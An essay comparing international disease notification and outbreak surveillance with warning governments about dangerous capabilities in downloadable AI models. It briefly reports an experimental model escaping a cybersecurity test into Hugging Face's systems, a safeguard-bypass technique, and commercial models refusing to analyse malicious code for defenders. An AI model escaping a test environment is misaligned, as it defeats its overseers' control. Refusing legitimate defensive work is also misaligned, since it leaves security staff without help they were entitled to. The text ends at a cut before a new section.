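# Public-health alerting and international notification as models for warning governments about dangerous AI capabilities

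## Why downloadable AI models raise a public-health kind of warning problem

Public-health alerting is the practice of warning people about a health danger found elsewhere that they may have to act on. Between countries, it runs mainly under the International Health Regulations (IHR), the binding rules under which states report health events to the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency. No treaty of comparable reach covers the discovery that an artificial intelligence (AI) model can, for example, help someone break into a power grid or make a weapon. Health officials have worked for well over a century on the difficult task of getting whoever finds a danger to warn everyone else early enough, so their rules are an obvious place to look for ideas. The comparison is closest when anyone can download the AI model.

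### Weights, and why nobody can take them back

An AI model of the kind that runs a chatbot is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. The developer produces the weights through training, a long computation that adjusts them until the model does well on its training data. Anyone with a copy of the file can run the model or modify it with further training.

Most of the strongest American models are hosted, meaning the weights stay on computers the developer controls and customers send requests over the internet. An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has made available to download. People often call these models "open source", but Hall points out in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* that the term is loose, because the developers usually keep the training data and code private.

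A developer can withdraw a hosted model completely, as Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, did in June 2026. On Friday 12 June the US Commerce Department barred it from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and that the company disabled both models for every customer late that evening. Anthropic described the product as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that the company shut out everybody because it could not check each user's nationality in real time. On 30 June Anthropic announced that the department had lifted the controls and that access would start to return the next day (notice reposted by Willison, 2026).

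A developer who regrets publishing a model's weights can take down the download page and put up a safer version, but neither step affects the copies people already have. Those copies spread quickly, according to the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, and making a downloaded model behave in ways its developer did not intend takes little skill or money. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter of 24 July, defends open weights but accepts that released weights are beyond their developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Its more than 200 signatories include Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI.

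An essay in Tech Policy Press disputes how much this matters. It argues that a US ban could reach the companies people rely on to download weights, such as Hugging Face, a large public library of models, or to rent servers to run them, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. That is a fair point about ordinary users and about very large models, which need more hardware than most people own. It is weaker for the people a warning would be about, because they need only one copy, and the essay concedes that US law cannot easily reach computing facilities offshore.

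### The argument over release

The July letter responded to alarm that Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traced to the debut of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American systems at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration was considering action against open models at the time. China's Commerce Ministry also discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai how to curb overseas access to their most advanced models, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. The options went as far as barring public release.

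Microsoft and the other signatories claim some commercial benefits for open models, namely cheaper access for small firms and universities, more competition, and customers' control of their own data. Many of the signatories build or host such models, so they stand to gain. They also argue that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, and at least one good example supports this. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's staff tried to investigate with commercial American models. Those models refused to analyse some of the malicious code, Hall reports, and Hugging Face turned to a Chinese open-weight model instead.

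The June shutdown added another argument for downloadable models, because a customer who holds the weights cannot lose access through an order from Washington. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, noted that the Japanese laboratory Sakana was soon advertising a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", so the selling point was that access could not be revoked.

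In a post that Anthropic published in July 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that open-weight models potentially carry more risk than closed ones because it is very hard to apply guardrails to them or monitor their use, and because nobody can withdraw them. Safeguards on hosted models can fail too. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that sophisticated attackers who get ten attempts still bypass safeguards about half the time, but the developer of a hosted model can watch for this and respond. Amodei did not ask for a ban on American businesses using open-weight models, because he did not think legitimate American businesses were the ones likely to misuse them.

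The two camps agree about the effects of release, even though they disagree about whether to restrict it. The agreement matters more for warnings, because a government that banned all future releases would still have to deal with the weights people had already downloaded and any capabilities people later discover in them.

### What a capability warning is

People who work on AI policy use "dangerous capability" for an ability that would give a user serious help in doing harm on a large scale, or that would let a model do such harm when no user wanted it. Three domains come up most often:

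- cyberattack, which includes finding flaws in software and writing code to exploit them;
- help with making or using biological or chemical weapons;
- loss of control, where a model acts against the wishes of the people running it and they cannot stop it.

Developers and government AI institutes in Britain and the United States now treat a major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical terror attack as a credible concern, according to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*.

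A model's capabilities can't be read directly from its weights, so testers have to draw them out by finding the right instructions, connecting the model to tools or training it further. This process is called elicitation. Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at Cambridge whom Hall interviewed, locates much of the danger in the "harness", the software around a model that lets it act on its own. A better harness can appear long after the weights are released. A developer's pre-release tests therefore establish only the minimum a model can do, and someone unconnected to the developer may discover a dangerous capability months later, when copies are already widely distributed.

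A capability warning is a message that a model can do something dangerous, sent whether or not harm has occurred. An incident report describes harm, or a near miss, that has already happened. The break-in at Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 was an incident, with a victim and an intruder to identify. The Commerce Department's order that June rested on a capability finding. Officials told Anthropic they had learned of a technique for bypassing Fable 5's safeguards and reaching its hacking abilities. Anthropic replied, in Kahn's account, that the technique was narrow and would draw similar abilities out of other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Two parties could accept every fact about such a test and still disagree about whether it deserved an alarm, which is much less likely with a break-in.

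One difference from disease weakens the analogy. A case of cholera happens in a particular town, and a quick warning can reach other places before the infection does. But a capability in published weights is present in every copy from the day of release, even if the copy's owner doesn't know about it. A warning can still come before someone with bad intentions also discovers the capability and uses it.

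A warning can sometimes also come before a dangerous capability appears in downloadable models. The *International AI Safety Report* put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones in November 2025, and Kimi K3 suggests that the gap has not widened. Security researchers told WNYC in *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* that companies using closed models to find and patch flaws may stay ahead of attackers using open ones. By that reasoning, a dangerous capability found in a hosted model can be expected in downloadable models later, perhaps after some months.

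### Who can use the warning

A warning is worth sending only if the recipient can act on it; otherwise it just advertises the danger. Governments have many ways to respond to a warning about cyberattacks. They can order their agencies to install security updates sooner, press software makers to fix a whole class of flaw, and tell water and electricity companies to take control systems off the internet or rehearse manual operation. For biological weapons, firms that make DNA to order can screen customers and their orders more strictly, and health ministries can check drug stocks and brief hospitals on what an unusual cluster of patients might mean. There are fewer options for loss of control, perhaps little more than asking data-centre operators to look for computing jobs that nobody can account for.

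None of this requires getting the weights back. It is closer to what AI policy writers call resilience. According to a summary by IISD, a sustainable-development think tank, the International AI Safety Report of 2026 makes a similar recommendation for stronger critical infrastructure and institutions that can respond to novel threats.

Many governments need to hear about a dangerous capability in a downloadable model at about the same time. Their hospitals and utilities run much of the same software, and people in any of their countries may already have the model. If a firm in one country refuses a DNA order, the buyer can place it with a firm in another country whose government has not been warned. If governments are told one after another over several weeks, the warning is likely to leak before the last of them has acted. However, a warning sent to nearly two hundred governments will also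 reach some that would like to use the capability themselves.

### Disease reporting before 2005

Governments first met to agree common rules against epidemics at the International Sanitary Conference in Paris in 1851, but made almost no progress for decades. Britain opposed any rule that might hinder its trade and, according to *Adrien Proust*, a study of the French delegate of that name, argued that cholera spread through the general atmosphere and that quarantine was useless against it. The *International Sanitary Convention on Cholera and the Plague*, signed in Paris in 1903, finally required every government to notify the others immediately of the first recognised cases of either disease in its territory. WHO took over the task after the Second World War and issued its own regulations in 1951, but by the 1990s these covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. They also confined WHO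 to information that governments supplied, and governments that feared the political and economic consequences often supplied none (Baker and Fidler, 2006, *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations*). WHO began rewriting the regulations in 1995. Before it had finished, Fidler (2003), in *Emerging Trends in International Law Concerning Global Infectious Disease Control*, suggested that the whole approach might be "moribund", because trade law had taken over much of its role and WHO was turning from binding rules to informal information networks and non-binding recommendations. That article appeared in March 2003, as a new lung disease, severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), was spreading out of southern China. The outside world had first heard of SARS on 10 February through ProMED-mail, a non-governmental reporting service, a day before WHO's official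 report and three months after the outbreak began. SARS went on to infect 8,422 people and kill 916, according to *Is the reporting timeliness gap for avian flu and H1N1 outbreaks*. The World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, adopted the new regulations in May 2005; SARS pushed it to do so, according to *Use of Revised International Health Regulations during Influenza A (H1N1) Epidemic, 2009*.

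### Trigger, verification, recipients

Three questions apply to every warning system, for diseases or for AI models. What triggers a report? Who verifies it? Who must be told?

A duty to notify can be triggered by a fixed list or by a government's judgement. The old health regulations used a list that did not include SARS, so they did not require China to report it. A fixed list of dangerous AI capabilities would likewise omit any that nobody had foreseen. The alternative is to make states report anything serious and unexpected, but Fidler pointed out before the regulations had been fully revised that a government that prefers silence can always say it did not think the event was serious. The 2005 regulations combined a short list with a flowchart for everything else. Both kinds of trigger also depend on someone looking for the danger. The 1903 convention warned that notification was "of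 no real value" unless governments found out in time about cases on their own soil, and a government that has no one testing AI models has the same problem now.

Warnings about models with published weights are easier to verify than warnings about outbreaks. In early 2003 China obstructed the entry of WHO's assessment teams, as *China's Engagement with Global Health Diplomacy* describes, and WHO could do little about it. No government can keep testers away from a model they can download, so a laboratory in another country can repeat the experiment on exactly the same model if it has the hardware and expertise. But if the second laboratory doesn't find the dangerous capability, the reason may only be that its elicitation was worse.

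Under the 1903 convention, notices went to foreign diplomats in the capital of the infected country. The 1926 version (U.S. State Department, *Treaty Series No. 762*) also required a simultaneous notice to a central office. The 1903 convention tried to protect the sender by providing that notification of a first case would not, by itself, bring restrictions on the place that reported it. In computer security, whoever finds a flaw customarily tells the software's maker first, in private, and gives it time to prepare a fix. That works because users will install the fix. The maker of an open-weight model has nothing comparable to send out, so telling the developer first helps much less, and the case for telling governments early is correspondingly stronger.

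## What states must report under the International Health Regulations

The 2005 revision of the regulations took effect in June 2007, and governments have amended it three times since. The version WHO treats as current dates from 19 September 2025 and includes a large package of changes that the World Health Assembly adopted in 2024. The regulations bind 197 states, called States Parties, though some have stayed with an older version.

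The present rules cover any "event" rather than three named diseases. WHO's *International Health Regulations (2005)* define an event as "a manifestation of disease or an occurrence that creates a potential for disease", and disease includes illness from poisons and radiation as well as infections. A chemical leak upstream of a city can therefore be reportable before anyone falls ill, which makes the duty to report closer to a capability warning than the word "outbreak" suggests.

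The drafters did not have AI models in mind, but a very literal reading of "an occurrence that creates a potential for disease" would also cover a published model that can guide someone through making a pathogen. Even that reading would not cover a model that only helps with hacking.

### From a local clinic to WHO

Reporting starts with whoever first sees the patients. Annex 1 of the regulations lists the abilities every state must build. At the local level, the main one is noticing more illness or death than is normal for that place and time of year. Local staff must immediately pass symptoms, laboratory results, numbers of cases and deaths, and anything that affects how the disease spreads to the next level of authority. A province or similar authority then confirms the report and, if it looks urgent, sends it to national officials, who must be able to assess every urgent report within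 48 hours. Each state had five years to build these abilities and could ask for extensions.

For the national assessment, a state uses the Annex 2 decision instrument, a flowchart for determining whether it must notify WHO. If it must, Article 6 requires it to do so within 24 hours and to describe any health measures it has already taken in response. The notification goes through the National IHR Focal Point, the office in each state that exchanges IHR messages with WHO at all hours. The Focal Point does not necessarily assess the risk itself. Many countries had nobody in charge of implementing the regulations more generally, so the 2024 amendments also require a National IHR Authority to coordinate that work.

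The 24-hour notification deadline starts at the assessment, which may come long after the first case. States must have the ability to assess events within 48 hours, but that requirement is a weak check on a government that doesn't want to reach a conclusion. A health ministry that spends three weeks assessing an outbreak can still meet the 24-hour deadline. An AI rule with the same wording would allow even longer delays, because a laboratory can keep testing a model for months before it calls its assessment complete.

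Under Article 6, the state must keep reporting after its first message. Its reports should include case definitions, laboratory results, the source and type of the risk, the numbers of cases and deaths, the control measures in use, and any difficulties the state faces or support it needs. If the event involves radiation or another matter that a different international body handles, WHO must pass the notification to that body at once.

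Three other articles cover situations that the basic duty might miss:

- Article 7 applies when a state has evidence of an unexpected or unusual event on its territory that may amount to an international emergency, whatever its origin. The state must give WHO all the relevant public health information. The phrase about origin brings in laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks.
- Article 8 deals with uncertainty. A state that lacks the information to complete the flowchart should still keep WHO advised and consult it about what to do. WHO generally keeps these consultations from other governments at first.
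- Article 9(2) covers dangers found abroad. A state must, "as far as practicable", tell WHO within 24 hours of receiving evidence of a risk outside its territory that could spread disease internationally, where the evidence is an imported or exported human case, disease-carrying animal or insect, or contaminated product.

Of these provisions, Article 9(2) comes closest to what a warning about downloadable weights would need. If a British laboratory finds a dangerous capability in a Chinese or American open-weight model, the capability came from abroad but is already present in Britain. Article 6 would handle this badly because it puts the duty to notify on the state where the event is occurring, and people may have copied the weights to most countries.

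The words "as far as practicable" give states wide discretion. When the United States accepted the 2005 regulations, it recorded its understanding that a notification would not be practicable if it undermined its armed forces' ability to operate effectively. This exception is narrow for disease, but for AI it could exempt most of what the rule is meant to cover, since some of the agencies best able to find a model's hacking abilities may also want to use them.

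### The lists and the four questions

Annex 2 sorts events into three groups before anyone answers a question.

The always-notify list has four entries, and one case of any of them is enough:

- smallpox;
- poliomyelitis due to wild-type poliovirus;
- human influenza caused by a new subtype;
- SARS.

A second list contains diseases that have shown they can cause serious harm and spread quickly across borders. A state must put any event involving one of them through the four questions, but the answers may mean that it need not notify:

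- cholera;
- pneumonic plague;
- yellow fever;
- viral haemorrhagic fevers, such as Ebola, Lassa and Marburg;
- West Nile fever;
- other diseases of special national or regional concern, such as dengue fever, Rift Valley fever and meningococcal disease.

The third group is any other event of potential international concern, including events of unknown cause. States assess these using the same questions. After COVID-19, the 2024 amendments added a specific mention of clusters of severe acute respiratory disease with an unknown or novel cause.

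The four questions come with more detailed prompts and non-binding examples:

1. **Is the public health impact serious?** The answer is yes if there are many cases or deaths for that place, time or population, if the event could have a high impact, or if the country needs outside help. Signs of a high impact include sick health workers, a treatment that has stopped working, and an outbreak among refugees or children.
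2. **Is the event unusual or unexpected?** Examples are an unknown cause, an odd route of transmission, worse illness than expected, or the return of a disease that the country had eliminated.
3. **Is there a significant risk of international spread?** Officials look for links to similar events in other countries and for anything that could carry the danger over a border, such as a patient's recent travel or a pilgrimage.
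4. **Is there a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions?** One prompt concerns restrictions after similar events in the past. Others concern exported goods, international gatherings and tourism, and whether foreign officials or international media have asked for information.

The state must notify if any two answers are yes. If fewer than two are, it need not notify yet, but it must reassess when it learns more.

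A state can answer yes to the first question without any patients, because the listed signs of high impact include a significant risk "even if no or very few human cases have yet been identified". Under the last prompt of the fourth question, a few calls from foreign journalists can be enough for a yes, so outside suspicion counts towards the duty to report even when the government thinks nothing is wrong. This seems sensible to me, since governments that would rather stay quiet are often the ones that get such calls.

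### One case of flu and a cluster of cholera

Suppose a poultry worker goes to hospital with a fever, and the national laboratory finds an influenza subtype that has not circulated in people before. Officials skip the four questions and the Focal Point notifies WHO within 24 hours, even if the worker has recovered and nobody else is ill. The reason given next to the list in the flowchart is that a single case is unusual or unexpected and may have a serious impact, which in effect answers yes to the first two questions in advance.

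The entry names a category rather than a specific virus, so it covers subtypes that nobody has seen yet. This partly solves the problem that SARS exposed in the old list. But a laboratory still has to identify the subtype, so if the hospital writes down "influenza" and sends no sample, the state will never learn that it had something to report.

Suppose that twelve people catch cholera in a district that has cholera every rainy season. Cholera is on the second list, so officials must work through the four questions. Twelve cases is normal for the season, the usual treatment works and the district is coping, so the impact is not serious. The outbreak is not unusual either. The patients have not travelled, and there is no sign of a link to cases in another country. The fourth question is harder because countries have often restricted trade and travel over cholera, and a strict reader of the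 first prompt would answer yes for that reason alone. With only one yes, the state does not have to notify WHO, but it can still consult WHO under Article 8.

One more yes would make the cases notifiable. If the bacteria resist the usual antibiotics, treatment failure makes the impact serious. If the district has a busy border market, there may be a significant risk of spread. Whether the twelve cases are notifiable can therefore depend on facts that officials may learn days later and on how strictly they read a prompt.

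### How reliably officials use it

The regulations require regular checks on how Annex 2 is working. The first were in 2009 and 2010, according to WHO's *Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations (2005)*. One was a WHO-funded survey that Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues reported in *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?* in 2011. They invited 193 Focal Points to judge ten short fictitious events, and 142 did so. Seven public health experts judged the same events separately, and the researchers counted an answer as correct if at least five experts gave it.

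By that standard, five events were notifiable and four were not. The experts could not agree on the tenth, an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease in animals. The median Focal Point correctly identified four of the five notifiable events (sensitivity) and correctly ruled out two of the four non-notifiable events (specificity), raising false alarms on the other two.

Focal Points mostly agreed about obvious cases, such as drinking water full of arsenic. They split over a moderate rise in dengue, because nobody had said how large a rise counts as serious, and over bacteria resistant to every antibiotic, because it was unclear whether growing resistance is still "unexpected". Five of the events were notifiable, including a case of wild polio, which states must always report. No more than 91% of Focal Points called any one event notifiable, so at least 9% did not say that the polio case was.

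About 64% of respondents also broke the two-yes rule at least once, often by finding two criteria met and then deciding against notification. This did little harm, because if every Focal Point had applied the rule to its own answers, median specificity would have fallen to one out of four, with no significant gain in sensitivity. The officials' judgement filtered out some of the false alarms that the rule would have produced.

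Nine events make a very small test, but *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* (Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues, 2012) used 175 real past events. One investigator applied Annex 2 to each event using only the information available when it happened. Three experts who did not know the investigator's answers then judged, with hindsight, that 46 of the events had really been of international concern. Annex 2 had flagged 44 of those 46, and 80 of the other 129.

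| Evaluation | Events with a clear expert answer | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| WHO workshop, 2006 | 10 | 100% | 55% |
| Haustein and colleagues | 9 | 80% | 50% |
| Edelstein and colleagues | 175 | 95.6% | 38% |

The workshop figures come from Edelstein and colleagues, who note that the workshop's methods were never published. The three exercises differ too much to compare closely, but all found that the instrument misses few notifiable events and flags many that are not notifiable.

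Both research teams thought it was right to accept false alarms in order to miss fewer real events. If a state misses the start of a pandemic, other countries lose time to respond, whereas a false alarm takes up some WHO staff time. Both teams also said that this trade-off works only while there are few reports. Suppose that people testing AI models produced 1,000 worrying findings a year, of which 50 deserved an international warning. An instrument with the accuracy that Edelstein and colleagues measured would pass on 48 of the 50, along with about 590 that did not deserve a warning, and recipients would soon stop reading them. Automated testing could easily produce that many findings, so an AI version would need either stricter questions or someone to check reports before they went out to every government.

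The 2012 study suggests which questions to tighten. The investigator's answers matched the experts' judgments in hindsight in 96% of events for travel and trade restrictions and 81% for international spread, but in only 58% for unusualness and 50% for seriousness. The questions about unusualness and seriousness would carry over most easily to AI, where "serious" and "unexpected" are at least as hard to define.

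Neither study tested whether governments report. Haustein and colleagues asked what officials *should* notify, and respondents may have given the answer that looked responsible. The researchers cite a WHO audit that found Focal Points were "not yet a major source of early information". Since officials could use the flowchart well enough, the researchers suspected that the causes were weak surveillance, information getting stuck inside governments, and political or economic worries, which a better flowchart would not fix.

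### Declaring an emergency

Notification informs WHO of an event but does not raise the formal alarm, which is the declaration of a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). The regulations define a PHEIC as an extraordinary event that poses a risk to other states through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. Only WHO's Director-General can declare one.

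Under Article 12, if the Director-General thinks an emergency is under way, they first consult the state where it is happening. If the two agree, the Director-General asks an Emergency Committee of outside experts what to recommend. If they still disagree after 48 hours, the Director-General asks the committee whether there is an emergency, then decides. The affected state has a right to be heard but cannot veto the decision. The Director-General must consider the state's information, the Annex 2 criteria, the committee's advice, the scientific evidence, and the risks of harm to health, spread, and interference with international traffic.

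The Director-General can then issue all states temporary recommendations, which the regulations define as "non-binding advice". Emergency Committees still meet regularly. In November 2026, WHO (2026) updated its recommendations on an Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo after one of these meetings.

The 2024 amendments added a higher level, the "pandemic emergency". To declare one, the Director-General must first find that there is a PHEIC and that a communicable disease is causing it. The disease must also meet all of these conditions:

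- it has spread widely to and within several states, or is at high risk of doing so;
- it exceeds the capacity of their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so;
- it is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so;
- it requires rapid, equitable and enhanced international action that involves whole governments and societies.

A chemical release could be a PHEIC but never a pandemic emergency. The new pandemic emergency level is partly a signal to ministers outside the health department. It also has practical effects, because WHO has duties during either kind of emergency to help countries get vaccines, medicines and other health products.

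During the negotiations, some governments also wanted a lower level, an "early action alert" for events that fell short of a PHEIC but still called for WHO recommendations. Member states rejected it. WHO can still send information to governments in confidence, but it has no formal public alarm below the PHEIC. Most AI capability warnings would belong at this missing level, because governments would need to hear about the finding and act on it, but declaring an international emergency before any attack would look excessive.

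### Binding by default, with no penalties

The IHR bind every WHO member automatically, except those that object by a deadline. WHO's constitution lets the Assembly adopt certain regulations this way, whereas most treaties bind only the states that choose to join. This default is a large part of why nearly every country is a party to the IHR.

The Assembly adopted the latest amendments by consensus on 1 June 2024, and the Director-General notified governments on 19 September. States then had ten months to reject them, and the amendments took effect after twelve. A 2022 amendment had shortened those periods from eighteen and twenty-four months. A state that rejects an amendment remains bound by the previous version. A state can also accept the regulations with a reservation, which excludes or changes part of its obligations, but other states can object. India, for example, reserved the right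 to treat a whole country as infected with yellow fever once that country had notified a case.

The regulations set no penalty for failing to notify. They provide for negotiation and arbitration, but arbitration is compulsory only for states that have agreed to make it so. The limited pressure to notify comes from the risk of being found out, since WHO can take up reports from unofficial sources and ask the state to verify them under Article 10. Fear of travel restrictions discourages notification, because Article 43 leaves other countries considerable freedom to impose them on a state that has reported.

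The United States and the European Union wanted the 2024 amendments to include a mechanism aimed more directly at compliance. Governments settled on a committee of States Parties to help with implementation, which was due to hold its first meeting in Geneva from 31 August to 2 September 2026. Its draft terms of reference based its work on "collaboration and peer-learning approaches". Ramakrishnan and Gopakumar (2026), writing for the Third World Network, an advocacy group, complained that the drafts would weaken states' oversight of how WHO carries out the regulations, but like the committee's supporters, they do not expect it to punish anyone.

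### The eleven rejections and the American position

Eleven states rejected the 2024 amendments. Seven of them (Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, the Netherlands and the Philippines) said they needed their parliaments' approval first and would withdraw their rejections once they had it. The shorter deadline probably caused some of these seven rejections, because ten months is not long for a parliament to approve a new international obligation. The other four states, Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States, seem to have objected for political reasons.

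Germany has since withdrawn its rejection. *Update from the World Health Organization*, a set of slides by two WHO officials, Shideed and Barragán Montes, does not list it among the holdouts and counts 184 of the 197 States Parties under the newest text. Canada withdrew its rejection later, so at most nine of the eleven rejections still stand. Iran, New Zealand and Slovakia were missing from the 184 for a different reason. They had rejected the faster timetable in 2022, so the 2024 amendments were due to reach them a year late, in September 2026.

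States that rejected the amendments to the International Health Regulations must still assess events with Annex 2 and notify WHO within 24 hours, because the earlier text also requires it. It is less clear how a pandemic emergency applies to these states, since they have not accepted that level of alarm. But every pandemic emergency is also a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), which they have accepted.

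The United States and forty other members first proposed revisions more than two years before the Assembly adopted the amendments, and the US government welcomed the result, according to *The United States Endorses Amendments to the International Health Regulations* (2024). After a change of president, however, the health and state departments rejected the amendments on 18 July 2025, a day before the deadline. The health department's announcement, *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025), claimed that the new text would let WHO order "global lockdowns, travel restrictions, or any other measures it sees fit".

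WHO replies that it cannot compel states to do any of this, and the regulations support this. They define both temporary and standing recommendations as non-binding advice, and Article 3 affirms each state's sovereign right to make its own health laws. The 2024 amendments changed neither point. A weaker version of the American objection is more reasonable, because the duty to report is binding and a declaration that the affected state opposes can still lead other countries to close their borders to that state. But both were already true of the regulations the United States had accepted, and rejecting the amendments did not change them.

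The United States left WHO in January 2026 but may still be bound by the regulations. The US health department assumed this was possible when it warned that the 2024 amendments would become binding "regardless of the United States' withdrawal from the WHO" unless the country rejected them in time. Article 64 also allows states outside WHO to be parties, and to withdraw from the regulations on six months' notice. However, it was written for countries that joined as non-members and does not clearly cover a member that leaves. Slides by Shideed and Barragán Montes, from December 2025 or later, list the United States as a party to the version without those amendments. The most likely reading is that it remains bound by that version until it gives separate notice, but this is open to argument.

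Relations have not improved since. In October 2026 the United States, Israel and Argentina opposed a United Nations declaration on pandemics that 153 countries backed, as Arete News' *U.N. adopts pandemic declaration as global health divisions deepen* (2026) reports. The regulations carry no penalties, so whether the United States would report an outbreak promptly depends more on its willingness than on how lawyers read Article 64. An AI agreement modelled on the regulations would also depend on that willingness, and US participation would matter more because American companies build most of the strongest AI systems.

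## Finding outbreaks from news and informal reports

WHO can ask a government about an outbreak the government has not reported, but it must first hear about the outbreak some other way. It usually does so through event-based surveillance, which means finding outbreaks from news, rumours and other informal reports. The older method, counting cases of known diseases at clinics and laboratories and looking for a rise, works well for measles but badly for a disease nobody has diagnosed yet. A local newspaper can report that nine people in one village have died of an unexplained illness before anyone has identified the disease.

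### ProMED, GPHIN and EIOS

ProMED started in 1994 as an email list. Readers send in what they have seen or heard, and staff add news stories and official bulletins. Moderators, who specialize in subjects such as virology or animal disease, choose what to publish, comment on what the facts might mean, and label unconfirmed posts as requests for information. Posts then go to all subscribers, including health ministries, journalists and hospital doctors, at about the same time.

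ProMED's SARS post of 10 February 2003 came from a retired US Navy doctor, who passed on a chat-room rumour that hospitals in Guangzhou had closed and people were dying, and asked whether anyone knew more. Scientists can also use ProMED to report findings without going through their governments. In September 2012 Ali Mohamed Zaki, a virologist in Jeddah, used it to announce that he had found a new coronavirus in a patient who had died. The virus causes Middle East respiratory syndrome. Saudi officials were angry, and Zaki lost his job.

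Canada's Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN) uses software to screen news before analysts read it. The Canadian government built the system with WHO in the late 1990s. It collects thousands of news items a day in nine languages and scores each for relevance. The software automatically publishes high-scoring items to subscribers and discards low-scoring ones, and analysts read the rest. The analysts also write a daily summary for Canadian officials. If an event looks serious, GPHIN can email a short alert to subscribers in Canada and abroad, including WHO.

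WHO's own system, Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), dates from 2017. According to WHO, more than 110 member states and around 30 organisations use it. It collects information from websites, social media and other public sources, both official and unofficial. The EIOS newsletter also describes a project to transcribe radio broadcasts, which should help in places where local news is mostly spoken. EIOS has no central editor, so each ministry's analysts filter the incoming reports themselves, with the help of relevance scores, and select items for their own officials to check. WHO (2025) describes this as a complement to what ministries learn from laboratories and hospitals.

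EIOS also takes in material from ProMED and GPHIN, so a rumour that appears in all three may come from one newspaper story. In that case, an analyst who counts it as three confirmations will greatly overestimate the evidence.

### How much gets through the filter

In June 2026, WHO's *Weekly Epidemiological Record* (2026) began to include counts of what WHO's own analysts screen and keep. The table adds up the counts for three of those weeks, the last in mid-August.

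| Step | 15–21 June | 29 June–5 July | 10–16 August | Total | Share of previous step |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Raw signals screened | 666,000 | 672,000 | 627,661 | 1,965,661 | |
| Signals categorised for detailed assessment | 36 | 14 | 20 | 70 | 0.004% |
| Signals escalated for action | 23 | 8 | 14 | 45 | 64% |
| New events verified | 4 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 18% |
| Rapid risk assessments published | 1 | none listed | none listed | 1 | 13% |

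About one raw signal in 28,000 gets a detailed assessment, and WHO verifies one new event for roughly every 246,000 signals it screens. Nearly all the filtering happens in the initial screening, and analysts escalate most of what they then examine closely.

The last two percentages are rough because WHO may verify an event weeks after the first signal, and the one published risk assessment, a global review of yellow fever, may not have come from that week's four events. WHO's *Alert and Response* also describes an initial risk assessment for every verified event, so the published assessments are only some of those WHO does.

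The survival rate depends heavily on what counts as a signal. Slides from WHO (2025) start further back, with 9 million pieces of information retrieved every month:

- analysts scan 60,000 signals, or 0.7% of what the system retrieves;
- they find about 1,000 of those relevant (1.7%);
- they highlight 40 events (4%);
- they verify 35 new events (88%).

That is about three times as many verified events per month as the 2026 counts imply, so the two sets probably use different definitions. WHO (2025), a report to the organization's member states, gives another ratio for 2024, with 494 verified threats out of 1.2 million signals, or about one in 2,400.

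These figures don't measure how many real outbreaks the filter discards. Measuring that would require comparing a sample of the discarded items with outbreaks discovered later. The counts do show that a fairly small team can monitor the whole world for a very wide range of hazards. The June signals included a missing radioactive source in the Americas, contaminated infant formula, and mass seal deaths from bird flu.

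### Whether detection has become faster

Emily Chan and colleagues published the best-known measurement in 2010, in *Global capacity for emerging infectious disease detection*. They took 281 outbreaks that WHO had verified between 1996 and 2009 and estimated when each one started, when someone discovered it and when the public first heard about it.

| Median time from the start of the outbreak | 1996 | 2009 |
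|---|---:|---:|
| To discovery | 29.5 days | 13.5 days |
| To first public report | 40 days | 19 days |

Both delays fell by more than half. *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014* (Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues, 2016) extended the study by five years and found that detection and public reporting had kept improving, but more slowly in recent years.

It is hard to say how much of this improvement came from news scanning, because over the same years mobile phones spread, laboratories got better, SARS frightened governments and the new regulations came into force. *Timeliness of Nongovernmental versus Governmental Global Outbreak Communications* tried to separate the sources by recording who first made each of 398 outbreaks public, and found that governments became quicker. ProMED and GPHIN may have caused this by leaving governments less time to stay silent,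 but the study cannot prove it. It also took its dates from ProMED posts, which makes it a little circular as evidence of how much ProMED helped.

*Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags* found shorter reporting delays in countries with more internet access and a freer press. This is only a correlation, and such countries also tend to have better hospitals, but it is consistent with how news-monitoring software works. The software is least useful where newspapers cannot print bad news, and governments in those countries are often the least likely to notify.

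Faster detection does not always change the outcome. *Did Advances in Global Surveillance and Notification Systems Make a Difference* reconstructs the start of the 2009 influenza pandemic, when patients in California and an outbreak in Mexico were found to have the same new virus. If the California samples had been tested a week sooner, the global alert might have come about a week earlier, around 18 April. By then Easter travellers had already carried the virus through both countries, so containment was unlikely anyway. The study still credits international communication with speeding up recognition, because no single Mexican or American finding looked exceptional at the end of an ordinary flu season.

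### The 7-1-7 target

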